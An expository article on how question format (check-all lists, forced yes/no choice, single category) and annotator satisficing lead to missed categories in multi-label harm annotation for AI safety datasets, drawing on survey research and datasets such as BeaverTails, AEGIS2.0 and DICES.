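# Satisficing and question format effects in multi-label harm annotation

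## How harm labels are collected and what annotators are asked

Multi-label harm annotation means labelling a text, an image or an AI system's answer with every category of harm that applies to it. The person who assigns the labels is an annotator, and an AI model that does the same job is an AI annotator. Developers need the labels mainly to build safety classifiers, models that decide whether content is harmful and often which category of harm it belongs to. Because one item can belong to several categories, an annotator who notices one harm still has to look for others and record them all.

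Survey questionnaires also often ask people to tick every option that applies. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) summarise research showing that respondents tend to pick the first one or two reasonable options and may never look at the later ones, whereas a separate yes or no question for each option gets them to consider each in turn. Stopping early is a form of satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of doing the work needed for the best one. Eckman and colleagues argue that labelling is similar enough to answering a survey for such findings to carry over. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly for harm labels, but much of the rest is still inferred from surveys.

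### An example post

Consider a social media post that threatens a named person, insults an ethnic group and reveals a home address. The annotator has a list of 14 categories, the one that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, drew up for pairs of questions and chatbot answers. Their definitions fit the post well enough:

- "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" includes hostility towards a group because of its ethnicity.
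- "Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement" includes threats against individuals.
- "Privacy Violation" includes doxing, the publication of someone's private details without consent.

These categories are first, third and fifth in the annotators' guide. A careful annotator could also argue for "Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice", which overlaps with hate speech (the two correlate at about 0.41 in the BeaverTails data). We assume that exactly three categories apply and eleven do not, so that there is a known right answer.

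A developer might use labels like these to train or test a classifier. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) did both in *AEGIS2.0*, training a version of Meta's Llama model on labelled prompts and conversations and holding back 1,984 items as a test set. Labels can also help to clean a language model's training text. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) list safety filtering of data among the methods that made the Llama models safer. In each case, the harm category matters as well as the verdict "unsafe". Ghosh and colleagues point out that a moderation system usually has to give users a reason when it blocks a request. If the record for the example post lists only the threat, a filter for leaked addresses will let the post through.

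Precision is the share of the items a classifier flags that are harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful items that it flags. A classifier can have high precision and very low recall. When Ji, Hong and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their data in 2024, it had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.05, so nearly everything it flagged was harmful, but it missed 19 in 20 harmful items. Both measures also apply to annotators. Someone who marks only the threat in the example post has a precision of 1, because that label is correct, and a recall of 1/3, because the post contains three harms. The miss rate, the probability that an annotator leaves an applicable category unmarked, is one minus recall.

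### Three ways to ask

In the check-all format, the annotator sees one list with the instruction to mark all that apply. The annotator finishes the example post by marking three boxes. The dataset records the other eleven as "no", including any that the annotator never reached. A blank next to "Privacy Violation" can mean that the annotator weighed the address and thought it harmless, or that the annotator stopped reading after the threat, and the finished labels are the same in both cases.

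In the forced-choice format, the annotator answers yes or no for every category, such as whether the post contains a threat or incitement to violence, involves financial crime, or violates someone's privacy. Every "no" is then an explicit answer, though it may still be a careless one. The annotator has to give fourteen answers where the check-all list needed three marks.

The remaining option is to ask for the single best category, or "none". This caps recall at one third for the example post, since even a perfect annotator can record only one of its three harms. Each response also carries less information, because there are only 15 possible answers, compared with 2¹⁴ = 16,384 for fourteen boxes that an annotator can tick independently.

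There is still a case for allowing only one label. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled the written reasoning of AI models sentence by sentence, giving each sentence one of 16 behaviours, such as playing down a risk or breaking a harmful task into steps. They criticise an earlier scheme for allowing several labels per step because they think this conflates distinct behaviours. A single label seems reasonable for a sentence with one function, but much less so for a whole post that contains a threat, an insult and an address.

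### What real datasets ask

Published safety datasets use all three formats, sometimes with instructions that change how annotators use them. Annotators for AEGIS2.0 worked from a check-all list, but Ghosh and colleagues told them to "Select the minimum set of category(s)" and to avoid overlap where possible. They could select three or four categories if the context called for it. The example post clearly falls under Threat, Hate/Identity Hate and PII/Privacy (PII is personally identifiable information), and arguably under Violence and Harassment too. An annotator who follows the instruction will leave out the last two. A short set of labels in AEGIS2.0 may therefore result from following the instruction as much as from low effort, which makes the dataset poorly suited to studying satisficing.

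*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used a forced-choice format. In the smaller of its two collections, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to 16 safety questions about each. The median time was two minutes per conversation. At that pace, a rater would need nearly twelve hours to give all 5,600 answers, or seven to eight seconds per answer, including reading time.

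BeaverTails is harder to classify by question format. Ji and colleagues report that their annotators did better after the team broke its standards into "a series of binary choice questions", which suggests forced choice. But they don't show the annotation screen, and elsewhere they call the same step a "multi-classification process". Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the change, but the team had also stopped asking annotators to label harms and rank answers in one sitting, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the question format.

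PKU-SafeRLHF is a later dataset from some of the same researchers. Ji and colleagues describe how humans and AI labelled it jointly, using 19 categories and three severity levels. They describe the guidelines and the platform in an appendix. The main text doesn't give the question format or the number of annotators per item.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each item one of 15 categories or none. For the image labels, two AI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o) judged each image separately, and the team kept only the images on which both agreed. Human reviewers later checked 4,500 items, a mix of images, requests and answers, and found 94.3% of them correct. This suggests the recorded categories are mostly right, but reviewers had nowhere to note a second harm because the format allows only one category per item. The agreement rule also removes an image that shows two harms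 if each model picks a different one, even though both are right. The collection therefore probably has a smaller share of images with multiple harms than the pool it came from.

| Dataset | Categories | Format | Annotators per item | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | 14 | Probably forced choice; no picture of the screen | 1 in the smaller release, 3.34 on average in the larger | "Safe" only if clear on all 14; no rule given for merging annotators |
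| PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues | 19, with 3 severity levels | Main text does not state it | Main text does not state it | Main text does not state it |
| AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues | 12 core, plus 9 that came out of free-text answers | Check-all, smallest set that fits | At least 3 | Majority vote on safe or unsafe |
| DICES (350 conversations), Aroyo and colleagues | 16 questions | Forced choice with "Unsure" | 123, or 104 after quality checks | One "Yes" makes that rater's verdict unsafe |
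| SafeAtlas-VL (images), Wang and colleagues | 15 | Single category or none | 2 AI models | Keep the image only if both agree |
| HarmThoughts, Kakkar and colleagues | 16 behaviours | Single category | 4 people for 691 sentences; 1 AI model for the full set | Majority vote among the people |

Even when a check-all list lets annotators mark several harms, the rule for combining their answers can discard some of them. Suppose three people label the example post. One marks violence, another marks violence and hate speech, and the third marks hate speech and privacy. A majority vote on each category keeps violence and hate speech but drops privacy, even though one annotator noticed the address. Taking the union keeps all three categories. Ghosh and colleagues used a union for the AI answers in AEGIS2.0. Three AI models judged each answer in the conversations that people had called unsafe. A majority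 vote decided whether the answer was unsafe, and the final label included every category that any of the models had marked. The weakness of a union is that it also keeps a category that only one annotator marked by mistake.

Keeping only the most common category discards even more information. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people why AI-generated images seemed harmful. For an image made from the prompt "A secretary sitting on the table", the tally was 19 for "sexual" and 18 for "stereotype". A dataset that kept only the leading reason would file the image under sexual content and lose the "stereotype" responses.

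The three imaginary annotators all agree that the example post is unsafe. Ji, Liu and colleagues report 81.68% agreement for BeaverTails, but this is agreement on the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", and an annotator can reach the right verdict on the example post by spotting any one of its three harms. Annotators can therefore agree on the verdict often and still miss many categories. Even the verdict can be unreliable under forced choice. Aroyo and colleagues found that experts called 30% of the DICES conversations unsafe when most raters had called them safe, and 4% safe when most raters had called them unsafe. Some datasets have no agreement figure. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French and found that the figure was missing most often for the language with the fewest resources.

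### Four steps from the post to the labels

Eckman and colleagues describe answering a survey question as a sequence of four mental steps, a model they take from Tourangeau and other survey researchers. Applying this survey model to the example post illustrates where a harm can go unlabeled.

In the first step, comprehension, the annotator has to understand the post and the question, including what each category covers. For example, the name "Privacy Violation" doesn't make clear whether the category includes an address that anyone could look up. The BeaverTails guide treats home addresses as private and exempts public places, but survey respondents tend to skip instructions, and an annotator who has skipped the guide will have to guess.

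The next step is retrieval, which in a survey means searching one's memory for something like the date of the last doctor's visit. In annotation, most of the material is on the screen, and the annotator needs memory for the rest, such as the guide's instructions on threats or whether a particular word is an ethnic slur. An annotator who doesn't know the slur will miss the insult even when trying hard.

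Integration means combining the pieces into a judgment. The address alone might be part of a party invitation, but next to a threat against the person who lives there, it helps readers find the target. An annotator who judges each sentence separately may miss that connection.

In the last step, mapping, the annotator fits the judgment to the available options. BeaverTails has no category called "threat", so the annotator must work out that threats belong under "Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement". The insult could go under hate speech, discrimination or both. When Ji, Hong and colleagues wrote the PKU-SafeRLHF categories, finer divisions produced more overlap, and "Economic Crime" and "White-Collar Crime" had a correlation of 0.55.

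People can also go back a step, which may be the most important part of the model for harm labels. An annotator who has noticed only the threat may reach "Privacy Violation" in the list, remember the address and look at the post again. The options work as reminders only if the annotator reads them. Forced choice presents every category for an answer, while a check-all list lets the annotator mark the threat, feel finished and submit. The model therefore gives a reason to expect more missed harms from check-all lists, though only an experiment can show how many more.

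### How far labelling resembles a survey

Annotation tasks and surveys look alike on screen. In both, a person reads some material, reads a question and picks from a fixed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there an address in this post?) or a matter of opinion (is this remark offensive?). According to Eckman and colleagues, both also depend on accurate answers and on a suitable range of people giving them.

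A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, and individual respondents matter only as part of the sample. A labelling project produces examples from which a model learns to predict labels for unlabelled items. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) explain in their course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, that as a result, machine learning teams usually collect about three labels per item across thousands of items, while surveys collect full answers on fewer questions. With so few labels per item, one hurried annotator can determine whether a category ends up in the data.

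Annotation is also far more repetitive than answering a survey. A questionnaire moves from topic to topic and then ends, while annotators see one similar item after another, often until they choose to stop. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, each participant judged about 50 pictures. With the 14-category list in forced-choice form, 50 items would require 700 answers. Eckman and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that practice may make annotators more accurate, or that boredom and fatigue may make them take more shortcuts. The 2026 slides suggest that repetition makes labelling even more prone to such problems than surveys are.

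Most survey questions are about the respondent, while most labelling questions are about something else, such as a post or an image. This should remove some sources of error, because annotators don't have to remember last year's purchases, and saying that a stranger's post contains a slur is less embarrassing than admitting one's own prejudices. Survey findings explained by forgetting or embarrassment therefore probably transfer poorly to labelling, while those explained by people saving effort are more likely to transfer. However, some labelling questions are also about the annotator. Wang and colleagues asked participants how harmful they found each image themselves and, separately, how harmful others would find it. On average, participants rated the harm to others higher, so the wording of the question partly determines what the label records.

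Annotators' pay and working conditions vary widely. Ji, Liu and colleagues hired 70 full-time annotators for BeaverTails at an estimated 7.02 to 9.09 US dollars an hour, about two to two and a half times the minimum wage in Beijing. They sampled at least 10% of each inspected batch and accepted the batch only if at least 90% of the sampled labels matched their own. Eckman and colleagues, writing about crowdworkers in general, report that many earn less than the minimum wage and that reading violent and abusive material can harm them psychologically. Low pay and upsetting material both give annotators a reason to rush. Spot checks like those for BeaverTails give them a reason to be careful, one that ordinary survey respondents seldom have because their opinions can't be checked against correct answers. But a check on harm labels catches missing categories only if the reviewer looks for them.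 A reviewer who confirms only that the example post is unsafe and contains a threat will accept a label that omits the insult and the address.

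## Why annotators give answers that are good enough

Low pay, tedium and upsetting material all give annotators reasons to save effort. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick set out a theory of how and when survey respondents do this. He took the idea of satisficing from the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon, who had applied it to decisions in general in the 1950s. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) had already pointed out in *Satisficing* that interviewers ask for a lot of mental work in return for very little, and that many respondents probably lose interest long before the end.

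Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a scale of effort. At the top is optimizing, where the respondent goes carefully through all four steps of answering: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. Weak satisficing means taking every step, but less thoroughly. Strong satisficing means skipping retrieval and integration and picking whatever answer looks easy to defend, or any answer at all.

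The example post contains a threat, an ethnic insult and a home address, but a weak satisficer and a strong satisficer could both mark it only as violence. The weak satisficer reads it quickly, notices the threat and half remembers a rule about addresses. The strong satisficer sees some capital letters and clicks the box that suited the previous post.

Krosnick proposed that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation rise. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write the relationship as:

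p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The a's are weights. The fraction can't be a literal probability, because nothing keeps it below 1, but it does specify how the conditions combine. If difficulty doubles and motivation halves, the predicted tendency to satisfice quadruples. The fraction also implies that a longer category list should increase satisficing more among bored annotators than among keen ones. If the conditions were added instead, the increase would be the same for both.

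Roberts and colleagues checked the theory against 141 survey studies published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 74% of the studies that examined it, motivation in 68% and ability in 61%. Some of these effects ran against the theory, and 32 of the studies found no main effect of any condition. Sixty-four studies looked at more than one condition and so could have tested whether the conditions reinforce each other, but only half of those reported that they did. The survey evidence that each condition matters is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that their effects multiply is much weaker.

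### The three conditions in harm labelling

A question is difficult, in Krosnick's sense, if the wording or the options are hard to interpret, if the relevant information is hard to retrieve, or if something distracts the respondent. Harm labelling is often difficult in this sense. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) notes that extra label options generally yield more information but also increase the mental burden on annotators. Overlapping definitions add to that burden because the annotator has to compare categories with each other as well as with the post.

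Annotators may struggle most when a task requires them to apply definitions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the task's definitions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Harm labelling depends heavily on rules of this kind, such as the one on home addresses. However, results from emissions tables may not carry over to threatening posts, and low accuracy on hard items is weak evidence of low effort, because people can try hard and still misapply a difficult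 rule.

Ability includes general reasoning skill, practice with the topic and already having an opinion on it. For harm labels, it also includes proficiency in the language. Beck reports that, among annotators living in the United States, non-native speakers of English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did. This fits the theory if leaving a label blank is the easy answer, but not knowing a particular slur would explain the result just as well as low effort.

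Annotation seems to differ most from an ordinary survey in motivation, because most annotators work for money. Suppose a platform pays 10 cents per post. An annotator who spends 60 seconds on each post earns 6 dollars an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns 12. Neither earns extra for finding a second harm in a post. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but Beck points out that it rewards needless slowness.

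The evidence is mixed on whether better pay fixes the problem. According to Beck's review, crowdworkers on one large forum named money as by far their most important motive, and thought it more acceptable to exploit a badly paid task than a properly paid one. Yet several studies found that higher pay attracted more work without reliably improving the labels. In the emissions experiment, half the participants could win a bonus of 0.75 pounds for finishing in the top 10%, and it made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Perhaps they were already doing their best, or the bonus was too small and too unlikely to motivate them. A sense of purpose may help more. Beck describes an experiment in which some annotators learned that their labels would help medical research, while others got no context or heard that the requester would throw the labels away. The first group took part more often,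 labelled more and did better work.

Krosnick doesn't list distress among the conditions for satisficing, but it would fit there, because annotators who find an image horrible have a reason to stop looking once they have found one harm. Long runs of similar items cause fatigue, which in Krosnick's terms lowers motivation, but they also provide practice, which raises ability. The theory doesn't predict which effect is larger. Both points are inferences from the theory, and we can't use them to estimate how large the effect on harm labels would be.

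### Answer patterns the theory predicts

Satisficing should produce recognisable patterns in the answers. The entries in the right-hand column below are all predictions of how the survey patterns would appear in harm labelling.

| Pattern in surveys | Form of satisficing | Counterpart in harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first acceptable option | Weak | Marking the first category that fits, then stopping |
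| Acquiescence | Weak | Answering "yes" to categories that don't apply |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Choosing "unsure" when a second reading would settle the matter |
| Giving every item the same rating | Strong | "Safe" for post after post, or the same severity for every harm |
| Preferring to keep things as they are | Strong | Accepting a label that an AI model has already filled in |
| Answering at random | Strong | Marking boxes that have nothing to do with the post |

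Most of these forms of satisficing would produce too few harm labels, or labels in the wrong places. Acquiescence would produce too many. Krosnick reports that, across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, so some people seem to agree with a statement regardless of its content. A hurried annotator may therefore omit harms on a check-all list and report harms that aren't there when every category has its own yes or no question.

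In surveys, Roberts and colleagues found more consistent results for the order of the options and for "don't know" answers than for acquiescence and identical ratings. Beck says researchers have hardly studied speeding (answering implausibly fast) or straightlining (choosing the same label whatever the item) in annotation.

Identical ratings can distort the correlations between items as well as the individual answers. Krosnick and Alwin used a survey in which Americans rated how important 13 qualities, such as good manners and self-control, were in a child. Almost 10% of respondents gave all 13 the same rating. In the full sample, valuing conformity and valuing independence had a correlation of -0.12. As the researchers removed people who gave the same rating to most or all of the qualities, the correlation strengthened to as much as -0.47, which shows that a minority of low-effort answers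 had hidden most of the relationship. If some annotators give every harm the same severity, the severity scores for threats and insults could look more closely related than they are.

### Labels late in a session

The most direct evidence on fatigue comes from a 2024 study of hate speech annotation, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, which Beck wrote with Eckman, Ma, Chew and Kreuter and included in his thesis. The more tweets annotators had already labeled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically significant, and Beck describes it as small.

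The satisficing explanation would be that tired annotators stop looking for reasons to mark a tweet. But tiredness, practice and exposure to hateful language all increase as annotators complete more tweets, so the study can't separate their effects. Practice might make annotators less prone to overreact, in which case the later labels would be better. Exposure might shift their standard for what counts as hateful. An earlier study by Beck and colleagues gave some initial support for such a shift, since annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one.

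Knowing the right answer for each tweet would help distinguish the effects of tiredness from those of practice, because tired annotators should miss more real hate speech, while practised ones should raise fewer false alarms. But people often don't agree on whether a tweet is offensive. Rest breaks at random points might also help, since a break relieves tiredness without undoing practice.

### Shortcuts and the models trained on them

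Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, measured shortcuts in much more detail, though in a different kind of task. They paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to read short Wikipedia passages and write a difficult multiple-choice question about each one. They collected 1,225 questions from 73 people and recorded the workers' keystrokes and the time they took.

The researchers then looked for signs of several mental shortcuts:

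- little time spent on a question, in some versions relative to the length of the passage;
- little effort, judged by the length of the question and the amount of typing;
- putting the correct answer first among the options;
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage;
- reusing the same wording from one question to the next;
- copying text from the passage.

The researchers averaged each measure over all of a person's questions and combined the measures into an overall score. To check whether the scores were related to how people think, they gave 49 of the annotators cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with an obvious wrong answer that people can correct with a little thought. The shortcut measures correlated moderately with the test results, and the overall score correlated most strongly.

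Malaviya and colleagues next trained models on questions from the third of annotators who relied most on shortcuts, and compared them with models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. They tested both on the remaining questions. When annotators were selected by their overall shortcut score, accuracy was 83.4% for the shortcut group and 86.9% for the random one. Selecting those who spent the least time gave 84.3% against 87.4%, and selecting those who put in the least effort gave 85.1% against 88.6%. Selecting those who reused the most wording made no real difference (86.9% against 86.6%). So a model can lose around three percentage points depending on which annotators it learns from, at least when it has only a few hundred training examples.

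I think two of the weaker results matter more for harm labelling. The researchers tested whether crude models, such as ones that never saw the passage, could answer the questions. Questions from people who copied text or reused wording tended to be easier for these models, but across all annotators, the measures of time and effort were not strongly related to how easy the questions were. There was also no sign of fatigue, as the correlation between the shortcut measures and the number of questions someone had already written was never stronger than -0.09. However, the annotators were told to write at most 32 questions each, which is a short session compared with labelling hundreds of posts. Longer passages didn't lead to noticeably more shortcuts either, although in the theory, harder tasks do.

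A tick in a box also contains much less information about how someone worked than a written question does, because it has no length or copied phrases to examine. For harm labels, researchers would mostly have to rely on timing and on patterns across many items.

### When "yes" brings more questions

Some survey answers lead to follow-up questions. A respondent who reports owning a car may then have to give its age, price and mileage, while someone who says "no" goes straight to the next topic. After a few rounds, respondents learn that a "yes" brings more questions, and some begin to say "no" to avoid the extra work, which can happen even when they know the right answer. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting.

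Harm-labelling forms can easily create the same incentive. A form might ask for a severity rating and a supporting quotation for every harm the annotator marks. An annotator who labels the example post honestly then has to give six extra answers, which they could avoid by calling the post safe.

Beck and colleagues tested for motivated misreporting in the emissions experiment. Some participants only had to say that a suggested figure was wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure flagged fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the drop in flagged figures remained. They describe the tendency to avoid work as weak. Having to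 find the right figure may also have made some participants check the table and notice that the suggestion was correct. That would explain why they rejected fewer correct figures, but not why they missed more errors.

If the same thing happens with harm labels, overall accuracy would be a bad way to detect it. Suppose one annotator marks all three harms in the example post and wrongly adds a fourth, while another marks two of the three and adds nothing. Both are right on 13 of the 14 categories, even though only the second missed a harm.

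### Low effort, skill and honest disagreement

The researchers in these studies did not observe effort directly. Krosnick and Alwin admitted that they lacked "a clearcut approach to determining whether a respondent is satisficing", and used identical ratings as a stand-in for satisficing. But a parent may sincerely believe that honesty, self-control and good manners are all extremely important. Likewise, an annotator who marks twenty posts in a row as hateful may be answering with little thought, or may have received twenty hateful posts.

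Krosnick and Alwin also expected people with children to distinguish more carefully between the qualities, because the topic meant more to them, but the data did not show this. Less educated respondents did give more uniform ratings, as predicted. These results could be evidence for the role of ability and against that of motivation, or a sign that the measure picks up something other than effort. The theory is hard to test with this kind of data because it is compatible with either result.

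Speed has the same problem. An experienced moderator may recognise a threat in two seconds, while a novice puzzles over it for a minute and gets it wrong. In the emissions experiment, the correlation between total time and accuracy was below 0.04. When the researchers divided people into four groups by time and adjusted for other characteristics, the slower groups were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the later ones. They could have been making less effort or getting used to the task. The same three tables always came first, so the difference may also be because those tables took longer to read.

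Answers that look lazy can be careful. *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys* (2014) suggests that, for some questions, rounding may reflect more thought and produce better data, although survey researchers usually treat round numbers as a sign of satisficing. Trust can also look like laziness, because an annotator who trusts the system leaves the same record as one who can't be bothered to check it. In the emissions experiment, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics did.

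*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* examined whether the same respondents satisficed consistently across several surveys in a panel. Some age and education groups satisficed more overall, but the pattern didn't hold from one survey to the next. This evidence is about groups, not individuals, but it gives reason to doubt that a requester could predict careless annotation from someone's age or schooling.

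Agreement between annotators doesn't solve the problem either. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* starts from the prediction that low-effort answers make a questionnaire look more consistent than it is. Something similar could happen with harm labels. If two annotators stop after the threat in the example post, they agree completely, but their agreement falls if one of them reads on, even though the labels get better.

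Disagreement may come from values. Beck cites a study in which conservative annotators were more likely than others to call African American English toxic, and less likely to flag racist language. More effort from everyone wouldn't necessarily remove this difference. Beck separates objective tasks, where the aim is to find the true label, from subjective ones, where disagreement is informative. The example post involves both kinds of task. Because the guide treats home addresses as private, a blank next to "Privacy Violation" is probably a miss. A blank next to "Hate Speech" is harder to interpret, because the annotator may have considered the insult and decided that it wasn't hateful.

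## Undercounting on check-all lists

On a check-all list, a blank next to "Hate Speech" may not reflect a judgment. Sudman and Bradburn argued in 1982 that people leave boxes empty for several reasons, and *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) lists three of them: the option doesn't apply, the respondent is undecided, or the respondent overlooked it. An annotator of the example post might be unsure whether an address that anyone can look up is private and leave the relevant box blank, which the dataset would record as a "no".

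If many blanks are hesitations or oversights, the labels undercount the categories that apply. Forced choice removes much of the ambiguity because a skipped row can be told apart from a "no". Respondents could defeat the format by ticking "yes" where it applies and leaving the other rows blank, but on average only 2.7% did so in Smyth and colleagues' surveys.

A blank can also mean different things on different questions. Kaplan, Yu and Williams (2025), in *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options*, gave 1,008 members of a web panel the same questions in either check-all or forced-choice format. The check-all lists had no "none of the above" box. One question asked which of ten mobile apps people had used to buy something. In the check-all group, 14.9% marked nothing, and in the forced-choice group, 16.0% answered "no" to every app, so most of the empty lists probably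 meant "none of these". On a question about looking for work, 4.8% of the check-all group marked nothing, but only 0.8% of the forced-choice group answered "no" to every item and 5.3% skipped the question, so most of these empty lists look like skipped questions. An empty list of harms is ambiguous in the same way, because an annotator who finds a post safe submits the same form as one who clicks past it.

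### The size of the gap

The main evidence on undercounting comes from surveys about people's lives and opinions, not from harm labels. Researchers usually assign people at random to either a check-all list or a set of yes/no questions, then compare endorsement rates (the share of people who mark an option or answer "yes" to it).

Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn (1994), in *Do Respondents Really “Mark All That Apply” on Self-Administered Questions?*, compared yes/no and mark-all-that-apply formats on paper questionnaires given to US high school students. On three questions, students who had to answer yes or no to each option chose an average of 3.03, 2.47 and 1.18 options. Those who had to mark all that applied chose 2.86, 1.53 and 0.96. The yes/no averages were 6% to 61% higher, depending on the question.

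Smyth and colleagues extended the test to the web. They surveyed students at Washington State University twice online and once on paper, asking about topics from the campus food vendors they used to how the university should adjust its budget. In 16 comparisons, students marked an average of 4.1 options on check-all lists and 5.0 under forced choice. The difference was statistically significant in 15 comparisons and narrowly missed significance in the other (p = 0.054). Since the lists had between 9 and 15 options, the gap was about 7 percentage points per option.

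Much larger samples gave almost the same average. *Merely Incidental?* (Thomas and Klein, 2006) reports five web experiments on topics such as consumer protests and kitchen appliances, one of them with 25,800 people in eight countries. The average endorsement rate was 44.5% on check-all lists and 51.7% under forced choice. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 4,581 US adults about 12 unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. Endorsement was higher under forced choice for all 12, by an average of 8 percentage points. On the check-all list, 36% reported that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 52% when they had to answer yes or no.

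Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, found gaps three times as large. They asked British adults which of eight measures would reduce poverty and which of eight things they liked about their neighbourhood. The gaps averaged 25.0 percentage points for the poverty measures and 23.2 for the neighbourhood items. For example, 11.5% ticked higher income support on the list, but 46.1% said "yes" when it had its own question.

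Part of this gap may come from how people interpret the list, not from how much effort they make. People who see eight ways to reduce poverty side by side may pick out the best few, whereas people asked about each one separately only have to judge whether it would help at all. Annotators could interpret a list of harms the same way and mark only the worst harms in a post when the developer wanted all of them.

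At the other extreme, *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* (2021) reports hardly any gap. Respondents reported which well-known shopping websites they had used. In a survey of 201 people, the selection rate was 54.06% for the check-all list and 54.11% for a grid of yes/no questions. In another survey, 260 people answered the yes/no questions one at a time, and the rates were 55.4% for the check-all list and 58.5% for the yes/no questions. Neither difference was significant, although the one-at-a-time result is compatible with a true gap of up to 6.9 points.

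Thomas and Klein found a gap of 7.2 points using grids, which counts against the article's suggestion that large gaps may arise only when each yes/no question stands alone. The article also puts the gap in the Washington State surveys at less than one point, because it divides the average number of marks per question by the 128 options on all the questions together. Dividing by the length of each question's own list gives the 7 points above. A likelier reason for the small gap on the website lists is that they were short (four and six websites) and the answers were easy to recall.

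| Study | What people answered about | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues (2006) | Campus life, 9 to 15 options | About 7 |
| Thomas and Klein | Protests, purchases, snacks, appliances | 7.2 |
| Lau and Kennedy | Unpleasant experiences | 8 |
| Nicolaas and colleagues | Reducing poverty; liking one's neighbourhood | 25.0; 23.2 |
| *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items* | Shopping websites | 0.05 in a grid; 3.1 one at a time |
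| Kaplan and colleagues | Opinions of surveys; looking for work; appliances; apps | 15.0; 10.6; 7.7; 3.2 |

*Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes* (Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues, 2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that forced choice raised "endorsement levels" by a factor of 1.42. This is probably a ratio of odds (the share who say yes divided by the share who don't) rather than of rates. A factor of 1.42 for rates couldn't hold for common options, because an option that 75% of people tick on a list would rise to 107%. The odds reading also fits the large experiments better. In the Pew data, the average rate rose by a factor of about 1.31 and the odds by about 1.45. For Thomas and Klein, the figures are about 1.16 and 1.33. If 1.42 is an odds ratio, an option that 10% mark on a check-all list would get about 14% under forced choice, and one that 50% mark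 would get about 59%.

### Fewer misses or more false yeses

A higher endorsement rate isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Forced choice could make people notice options that apply to them, or it could make them say "yes" to options that don't. If an option applies to a share p of people, the gap between the formats is:

gap = p × (fall in the miss rate) + (1 − p) × (rise in the false-yes rate)

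If an option applies to 30% of people, the same 8-point gap between forced-choice and check-all endorsement rates could arise in two ways. Forced choice might have cut the miss rate by about 27 points without adding any false yeses, or it might have added false yeses from about 11% of the people to whom the option doesn't apply.

Smyth and colleagues favour the explanation that forced choice makes people think harder about each option. In their web surveys, students spent on average two and a half times as long on forced-choice questions as on check-all lists, and at least 45% longer on every question. Clicking "no" probably doesn't account for all the extra time. On the check-all lists, students who took longer than average marked 5.6 options, at least as many as the forced-choice group, while faster students marked 3.7 and favoured options near the top of the list. Under forced choice,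 slow and fast students marked almost the same number (5.2 and 5.0).

The comparison by speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers didn't assign students to answer slowly. Students who tick more options take longer, however carefully they read. Under forced choice, everyone clicks once per option, so the number of yeses doesn't affect the time taken. This difference would produce the same pattern even if students thought equally carefully in both formats. Nicolaas and colleagues also failed to replicate the finding. Their slower check-all respondents still chose fewer options on average than the forced-choice group, with 3.70 against 5.34 poverty measures and 4.11 against 5.77 things they liked about their neighbourhood.

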